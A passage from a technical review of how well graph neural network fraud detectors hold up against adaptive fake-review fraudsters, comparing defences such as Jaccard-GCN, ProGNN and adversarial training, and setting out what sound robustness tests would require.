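In this test, the simulated spammer chose its strategies at random rather than searching for the best response to Nash-Detect's final weights, so the test doesn't show how the detector would perform against a spammer who had studied it. During training, the spammer did adapt, and the harm stayed below the worst case for a single detector. The same was true when the team spread the fake reviews over fifteen days, mixed in four-star ratings, or removed any one of the detectors or strategies from the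 game.

Removing the top 10% or 15% of reviews instead of the top 1% also helped, sometimes reducing the practical effect on YelpChi to zero. But a 10% cutoff there would mean checking about 6,000 reviews, most of them honest, to find 450 fakes.

All this is only indirect evidence about GNNs, because none of the five detectors is a GNN, although the team says Nash-Detect could include deep-learning detectors. The team also acknowledges that Nash-Detect's guarantee covers only mixtures of the five strategies it trained on. None of these strategies changes the wording of reviews or deletes old ones.

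### Review queues and the cost of a miss

*PREF-Gate* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared fraud detectors, including GNNs, on the same splits of the Amazon and Yelp graphs, assuming that moderators can check 5% of the test nodes. On these two graphs, PREF-Gate is a set of decision trees, not a GNN. The trees use each node's features, the average features of its neighbours, and the difference between the two.

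| Detector | Amazon: fraud in the queue | Amazon: fraud found | Yelp: fraud in the queue | Yelp: fraud found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features only | 94.8% | 68.9% | 69.3% | 23.9% |
| CARE-GNN | 94.1% | 68.4% | 52.5% | 18.1% |
| BWGNN | 95.2% | 69.1% | 68.6% | 23.6% |
| Zhuo and colleagues' detector | 95.2% | 69.2% | 89.8% | 30.9% |
| PREF-Gate | 95.9% | 69.7% | 95.7% | 33.0% |
| Perfect ranking | 100% | 72.8% | 100% | 34.4% |

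Rejected reviews make up 14.5% of the Yelp graph and the queue holds only 5% of it, so even a perfect detector would find only about a third of them. Despite CARE-GNN's defence against camouflage, nearly half of the reviews in its Yelp queue were honest, and it did worse than a network that ignored the links. On Amazon, the choice of detector hardly mattered. These figures are closer to a platform's working conditions than AUROC, but they give every fraud equal weight, and the test includes no attempts to evade the detectors.

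*When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) compares models on Bitcoin transactions by the cost $r\cdot\mathrm{FN} + \mathrm{FP}$, where FN is the number of missed frauds, FP is the number of false alarms, and $r$ is the cost of a missed fraud relative to a false alarm. The table shows this cost as a share of what it would be if the model misclassified every transaction.

| Model | $r=1$ | $r=5$ | $r=10$ | $r=100$ |
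|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, features only | 0.313 | 0.291 | 0.288 | 0.286 |
| Neural network, features only | 0.484 | 0.241 | 0.211 | 0.184 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.465 | 0.231 | 0.202 | 0.176 |
| GAT | 0.461 | 0.195 | 0.161 | 0.131 |

The random forest has the lowest total cost if missed fraud and false alarms cost the same, but GAT has the lowest once a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm. GAT gains mainly because it catches more fraud while raising more false alarms, and a neural network that doesn't use the graph's links gains in almost the same way. The comparison also appears to keep each model's threshold fixed, whereas a platform that found misses expensive would lower the forest's threshold. The study had no transaction amounts, so it counts a large theft the same as a small one.

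Benchmarks still usually report detection scores. *FinFraudBench* (2026), a graph benchmark for financial fraud, uses AUROC, AUPRC, accuracy, recall and F1, which combines precision and recall. Its main experiments use test sets with equal numbers of fraudulent and honest transactions, so they don't reflect the load on a review queue when fraud is rare.

Review platforms could also borrow a method from auditing. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026) checks which types of anomaly in company accounts reach an auditor who can review only a limited number of entries. Scoring models by the types covered, rather than the number of anomalies found, changed which model ranked best. A review site could apply the same score to elite and new accounts, or to established and recently opened businesses, without estimating revenue.

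### Who loses money

Nash-Detect measures harm as the extra revenue of the business that bought the reviews, but fake reviews affect shoppers, honest sellers and the platform differently. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) estimated these effects for Amazon in *Misinformation and Mistrust*. They combined data on products from the Facebook groups described earlier with a survey of how many fake reviews shoppers expect, then used a model to simulate the same market without fake reviews.

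Fake reviews raised the ratings of products whose sellers bought them by an average of 0.7 stars. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* reports the study's newer estimates that dishonest sellers sold 27.2% more units and honest sellers sold 4.4% fewer. One estimate in the study's 2024 draft is that shoppers lost about 1% of the median purchase price, and another is lower.

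*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger loss, about 12 cents per dollar, in an experiment with 10,000 people in the UK. Participants chose among five equally priced products, and the treatment groups saw fake reviews for the worst one. In Gandhi and colleagues' model of Amazon, most purchases were of honest products, and honest sellers cut their prices to compete.

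Their simulations also show that better detection can cost the platform money. If Amazon removed all fake reviews but shoppers remained just as suspicious, shoppers would be about 0.8% better off and Amazon's revenue would fall by about 0.8%. Shoppers would no longer overrate the dishonest products but would still underrate the honest ones.

If shoppers also learned to trust the reviews, Amazon's revenue would be about 1% higher than it is with fake reviews, according to the draft's table. The draft's text describes a slight loss instead, but in the 2025 version Gandhi and colleagues conclude that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform.

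In the model, a fake review earns money for as long as it stays online, and most sellers who buy reviews recover the cost of their first one within a few quarters. A detector that removes a fake review after a week therefore prevents more harm than one that takes two months, but the two would score the same on recall and on Nash-Detect's practical effect. The Amazon and Yelp fraud graphs don't record prices, sales or removal dates, so researchers would need to add these to measure the financial damage of an attack on a GNN.

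## Tests of hardened detectors

Researchers have published dozens of general GNN defences that try to harden a model by cleaning the graph, learning a new graph, or training on attacked examples. They developed most of these on citation graphs, where linked papers usually share a subject, and usually tested them with attacks designed for an undefended model. Fraud graphs are structured differently, and fraudsters adapt to the detector they face.

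### Cleaning the graph

Jaccard-GCN deletes suspicious links before the GNN uses the graph. It measures the similarity of two linked nodes $u$ and $v$ as

$$J(u,v) = \frac{|F_u \cap F_v|}{|F_u \cup F_v|}$$

where $F_u$ is the set of yes-or-no features that node $u$ has, such as the words in a text. If the result is below a threshold, the link goes. GNNGuard makes a similar comparison at each layer of the network, using the cosine between the nodes' current descriptions. CARE-GNN's neighbour filter works on the same principle.

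These defences assume that genuine links join similar nodes and that attackers add links between dissimilar ones. Early attacks on citation graphs mostly added links between dissimilar papers. On a fraud graph, though, honest and fraudulent nodes are often linked for ordinary reasons. Even before researchers alter the merged Yelp graph, more than 80% of a rejected review's neighbours are recommended reviews. A filter that removed every link between the two groups would therefore cut the rejected review off from most of its neighbours.

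Fraudsters may also use links to similar-looking accounts as a disguise. Suppose a fraudster's account has long reviews, varied ratings, photos and an old sign-up date. An honest customer who reviewed the same product has the first three traits, so $J$ is 3/4. An accomplice who uses the same phone also posts photos, but gives only five-star ratings and signed up last week, so $J$ is 1/6. With a threshold of 0.3, the filter keeps the link to the customer and deletes the link to the accomplice. Without the filter, the fraudster would have needed a second phone to get rid of that link.

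SVD-GCN replaces the graph's adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps the strongest patterns of links and drops fine detail, because Nettack mostly changes the detail. Small fraud rings may be part of that detail. If groups don't overlap and everyone in a group is linked to everyone else, the largest singular value for a group of $k$ accounts is $k-1$. That value is 199 for the 200 reviewers of a popular product and 4 for five accounts on one phone, so an approximation that keeps only the strongest patterns would lose the links among the five accounts.

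*Self-Guided Robust Graph Structure Refinement* (In, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a similarity filter depends on features that an attacker hasn't altered. The test attack on Cora, a citation graph, changed a number of links equal to 25% of the original total. If every change added a link, about 80% of the links in the attacked graph would be genuine. Among the half of the links whose endpoints had the most similar features, 96% were genuine, but this fell to 88% when the attack also added random noise to the features. A fraudster who imitates honest users would probably weaken the filter more than random noise does.

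### Learning a new graph

ProGNN treats the recorded graph as a damaged copy and learns a replacement while it trains the classifier. In simplified form, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\mathbf{S}) + \lambda_1\|\mathbf{S}-\mathbf{A}\|^2 + \lambda_2\|\mathbf{S}\|_1 + \lambda_3\|\mathbf{S}\|_* + \lambda_4\sum_{u,v} S_{uv}\,\|\mathbf{x}_u-\mathbf{x}_v\|^2$$

$\mathbf{A}$ is the recorded table of links, $\mathbf{S}$ is the learned one, and $\theta$ is the classifier's weights. The first term is the classification error, and the second keeps the new graph close to the old one. The third favours few links, the fourth favours low rank, and the last penalises links between nodes with different features $\mathbf{x}$. ProGNN combines the assumptions of Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN, but it can keep a link that violates them if the link helps to predict the labels.

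The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that In and colleagues measured on Cora. SuperGAT, a GNN that learns a weight for each neighbour, has no defence here. RSGNN learns a new graph from the features. SG-GSR, In and colleagues' own method, starts from links between nodes that are similar in both features and position in the graph, adds other likely links, and learns from these which links to trust.

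| Model | No attack | Links attacked | Links attacked, noise in features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGAT | 85.4 | 62.6 | 56.5 |
| ProGNN | 82.9 | 70.7 | 47.7 |
| RSGNN | 85.1 | 81.8 | 65.7 |
| SG-GSR | 85.5 | 83.1 | 67.6 |

When only the links changed, RSGNN and SG-GSR recovered most of the accuracy that SuperGAT lost, but ProGNN recovered only about a third. With noise in the features, ProGNN did worse than the model without a defence, and even SG-GSR lost 18 points.

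ProGNN is also hard to use on large graphs because it learns a value for every possible link, which would mean about a billion values on the Yelp graph. It ran out of memory when In and colleagues tested it on PubMed, a graph of 19,717 papers.

### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training leaves the graph alone and changes how the model learns:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\tilde{G}\in\mathcal{B}(G)}\ \sum_{i} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i,\,y_i\big)$$

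In each round of adversarial training, the defender attacks the current model and trains it to reduce its errors on the attacked graph. For the attack, the defender can use any graph that an attacker could produce from the original within a set budget. The method doesn't assume that linked nodes are alike, but it does assume that these graphs include the ones real attackers will produce.

In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) found a flaw in earlier tests of adversarial training. The earlier researchers trained and tested on a single fixed graph, so the model had already seen the test nodes and their original links. A model could be perfectly robust in such a test by storing the clean graph and ignoring the attacker's changes, but it couldn't score a new account. Most of the gain in one earlier study came from predicted labels for the test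 nodes, which the researchers had computed on the clean graph. The usual random splits of the Amazon and Yelp graphs would allow the same mistake.

Gosch and colleagues kept the test nodes out of training. Their attacks could change up to 25% of the test nodes' links, and the number of changes at each node was limited to half its number of links. They computed the attacks on the model under test, including its adversarial training. GPRGNN is a GNN that learns how much weight to give to neighbours at each distance, including negative weights. Squirrel and the artificial graph are heterophilous.

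| Graph | GCN | GPRGNN, ordinary training | GPRGNN, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 72.0 → 45.3 | 74.2 → 50.8 | 73.7 → 70.1 |
| Cora-ML | 82.5 → 48.5 | 83.5 → 57.0 | 83.3 → 74.4 |
| Squirrel | 42.0 → 15.8 | 40.0 → 28.4 | 37.8 → 33.8 |
| Artificial | 62.0 → 45.1 | 86.5 → 59.6 | 85.5 → 67.0 |

These figures are the percentages of correct labels before and after the attack. They are the best evidence that a general defence can keep working, since the attacks took the defence into account and it lowered clean accuracy only slightly. The gain was smaller on the artificial graph, where the trained model still lost 18 points.

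Without the limit per node, GPRGNN learned to ignore almost all links on a small test graph, which made it robust but defeated the purpose of using a graph. On a platform, a user with ten product links can gain 200 more by reviewing a popular item, 40 times what this limit would allow. A detector trained against changes that large would probably learn to disregard shared products. It might still learn from shared devices, where new links are harder to create, if the training budget treated the two relations separately.

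### Attacks adapted to the defence

A defence that works against old attacks may fail against an attack designed for it. In 2022, *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* categorised 49 published defences and attacked seven popular ones, including Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, ProGNN and GNNGuard. The study excluded adversarial training.

They first worked out what each defence depends on, then tried simple attacks and attacks borrowed from other models. Next they searched for attacks using the defended model's weights. Where part of a defence blocked that search, they replaced that part with a smoother substitute during the search, then tested the resulting attack on the complete defence. A first working attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN.

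On average, the adapted attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% compared with attacks designed on an ordinary GCN. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well. SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% after the attacker changed 2% of the links. Only GRAND, which trains on randomly altered features, and a defence based on a softened median kept some advantage over the undefended GCN, and only in some settings.

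The successful attacks differed by defence. Adding links to nodes that already had many helped against SVD-GCN, while deleting links helped against GNNGuard, whose filter cannot restore missing links. Bahi's 2026 survey still lists GNNGuard and ProGNN as standard defences.

These results come from two small citation graphs and from defences that are several years old. The 2026 benchmark *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* covers more graphs and reports better results for defences. With one link change per target on Cora, Nettack misled a GCN on 29.6% of targets and GNNGuard on 6.8%. On PubMed the rates were 33.7% and 2.9%.

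However, the benchmark's attackers mostly didn't know which defence they faced, and the team didn't test attacks designed around a defence's mechanism. The team computed one standard attack directly on the defended models, and the results differed little from those of the version that used a surrogate model. That is some evidence for the defences, but the 2022 team had needed custom workarounds to break several of the defences it tested. In 19 of the benchmark's 45 evasion tests against defended models, the most damaging attack was a crude one that chose links by node degree and features, without any model. This suggests that the more sophisticated attacks weren't finding the defences' weak points.

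GNNGuard had a misclassification rate of 0.00 under every attack on Chameleon, a heterophilous graph, because it had deleted every link. The score is misleading, since the benchmark attacks only nodes the model classified correctly beforehand. A model that uses no links therefore gets a perfect score on link attacks, however many nodes it got wrong to begin with. A similarity filter could get a misleading score on a fraud graph in much the same way.

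Another defence, RUNG, did best on heterophilous graphs. On the Chameleon graph, the evasion attack that was strongest against a GCN misled the GCN on 62.4% of targets and RUNG on 0.9%. When the attacker changed the graph before training, the same method misled RUNG on 16.4%. No attack in these tests exploited RUNG's own design.

The choice of targets also mattered, since the attacks misled even undefended models on only 5–28% of the nodes with the most links. Accounts in the densely linked Amazon fraud graph would probably also resist one to five changes, but they might not resist the many changes that one review can make.

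### Better text features

Language models can also harden a GNN by turning a node's text into more informative features. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) tested 24 combinations of a language-model method and a GNN. One dataset was part of an Amazon co-purchase graph, where the task is to predict a product's category. Under the stronger version of Nettack, the accuracy of a GCN with simple word features fell from about 85% to 75% on the targeted nodes, while that of a GCN with features from the language model E5-Large fell from about 89% to 86%.

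The advantage also appeared on a citation graph of papers from 2023 or later, which most of the language models could not have seen in training. Using the language-model features to clean the attacked graph helped substantially.

The attacker knew the graph and some labels but not the victim model. The text attacks introduced typos, replaced words or rephrased sentences while trying to preserve the meaning. Fraudsters don't have to preserve the meaning, since they write the fake reviews themselves. Better features would help against disguised links as long as the wording revealed the fraud, but sellers have paid real customers to write convincing reviews.

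### The nearest tests to fraud detection

Nobody seems to have published a test of GNNGuard, ProGNN or adversarial training under attack on the Amazon, Yelp or Reddit fraud graphs. Zhu and colleagues left defences to future work in both their papers on poisoning anomaly detectors. The closest result on fraud labels is Choi and colleagues' attack on specialised detectors such as CARE-GNN. According to *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* (2022), research on recommender systems often uses fake-user detection as a preprocessing step to protect another model, so the fraud detector is itself a defence.

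Among tests of general defences, the one by In and colleagues came closest to using platform data. They built two graphs from Amazon reviews of garden and pet products, linking products that the same user reviewed, and simulated fraudsters who post fake reviews. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of predicting a product's category, not of detecting fraud.

| Model | Garden, clean | Garden, attacked | Pet, clean | Pet, attacked |
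|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGAT, no defence | 86.0 | 81.8 | 87.3 | 80.6 |
| RSGNN | 81.8 | 76.3 | 81.6 | 74.2 |
| SG-GSR | 88.3 | 83.3 | 89.4 | 81.9 |

Under attack, SG-GSR lost 5.0 points on garden products and 7.5 on pet products, while SuperGAT lost 4.2 and 6.7. In and colleagues present SG-GSR as robust because it still scored higher than SuperGAT after the attack, but its lead was larger before the attack.

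The largest gain in a security setting comes from a study of computer networks. Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, trained a GNN to label connections between machines as benign or malicious. Their simulated attacker controls an infected machine and hides its malicious traffic by opening ordinary connections to random machines.

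The defence trained the model normally for 100 rounds, then for another 100 with added copies of benign connections, moved to machines that had few connections. Attackers favour such machines because the detector has little other evidence about them.

For a botnet called Menti, hardening raised the detection rate under this attack from 0.027 to 0.926, averaged over attacks of different sizes. That average must exclude the case without an attack, because the unhardened detector already caught every Menti connection there. The F1 score on clean data was 0.996 both before and after hardening.

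Several features of the test make it doubtful that a fraud detector would gain as much:

- Menti was the best case among 13 kinds of malicious traffic.
- The added training examples were benign connections in unusual places, which is also what the main attack adds. Galli and colleagues warn that adversarial training generally works against predictable attacks and can give "a false sense of robustness".
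- The attacker didn't change tactics after the hardening.
- The attack added at most 20 connections, and the malicious connections kept their original features. A fraudster can rewrite a review and gain 200 links with another.
- The training labels came from known infections, whereas a review platform learns from labels that include fraud it missed.

Hardening also increased false alarms for another botnet, Virut. F1 stayed at 0.945 because recall rose, but precision fell from 0.979 to 0.947. The test had ten benign connections per malicious one, so these figures imply that false alarms rose from about 0.2% to 0.5% of benign connections. If only one connection in 1,000 were malicious, the same error rates would give a precision of about 32% before hardening and 15% after.

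### What a sound test would need

A test on a fraud graph should measure the attacker's budget in actions a fraudster takes, such as opening an account, buying a review or getting another phone. The platform's rules would then determine which links and features each action changes. A limit on the number of individual links changed can't reflect those rules. The attacker should also be able to change links and features together. Only one of the seven defences in the 2022 study came with any discussion of feature changes.

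Tests should assume that the attacker knows the defence. Real fraudsters usually won't, but they can try many approaches and keep what works, and a secret design may leak. "Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?" (2022) came with a set of altered graphs that serve as a minimum check for new defences. A defence that fails on any of these graphs isn't robust, but passing on all of them proves little. SVD-GCN, for example, would have passed part of the check if the check had not included an attack designed for that defence. When the attacker can make only a few changes to the graph, an exact verifier can prove whether any allowed combination of changes would alter an individual account's classification.

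Clean and attacked scores belong side by side, together with the score of a model that ignores the links. The 2022 study combined these in one measure:

$$\mathrm{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\mathrm{MLP}}\big)\,db$$

Here $c(b)$ is the detector's accuracy after the strongest known attack with budget $b$, and $a_{\mathrm{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of a neural network that uses only node features. The integral stops at $b_0$, the budget at which the detector is no better than that network and the platform could discard the graph without losing accuracy. The study then rescaled the result so that the feature-only network scores 0% and a perfect classifier 100%. In a fraud test, AUPRC or the amount of fraud found in a review queue of fixed size should replace accuracy. On the Amazon fraud graph, the feature-only network is within 0.01 AUROC of the best detectors, so even a small loss under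 attack would erase the graph's advantage.

The test accounts should be newer than the training data, which prevents the memorising that Gosch and colleagues found. Fraud should also be as rare in the test data as it is on a platform. In *GAD in the Wild*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) lowered the share of anomalies in three graphs to 0.5% and 0.1% and tested nine detectors without any attack. At 0.1%, many detectors found no anomalies. The exact figures are uncertain because the smallest graph had only about 20 anomalies at that level, but researchers can't tell whether a defence works if the detector has zero recall before the attack.

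Zhou and colleagues also tested the detectors on a social network of 5.8 million accounts. Eight of the nine ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte graphics card, and the one that finished doesn't use links.
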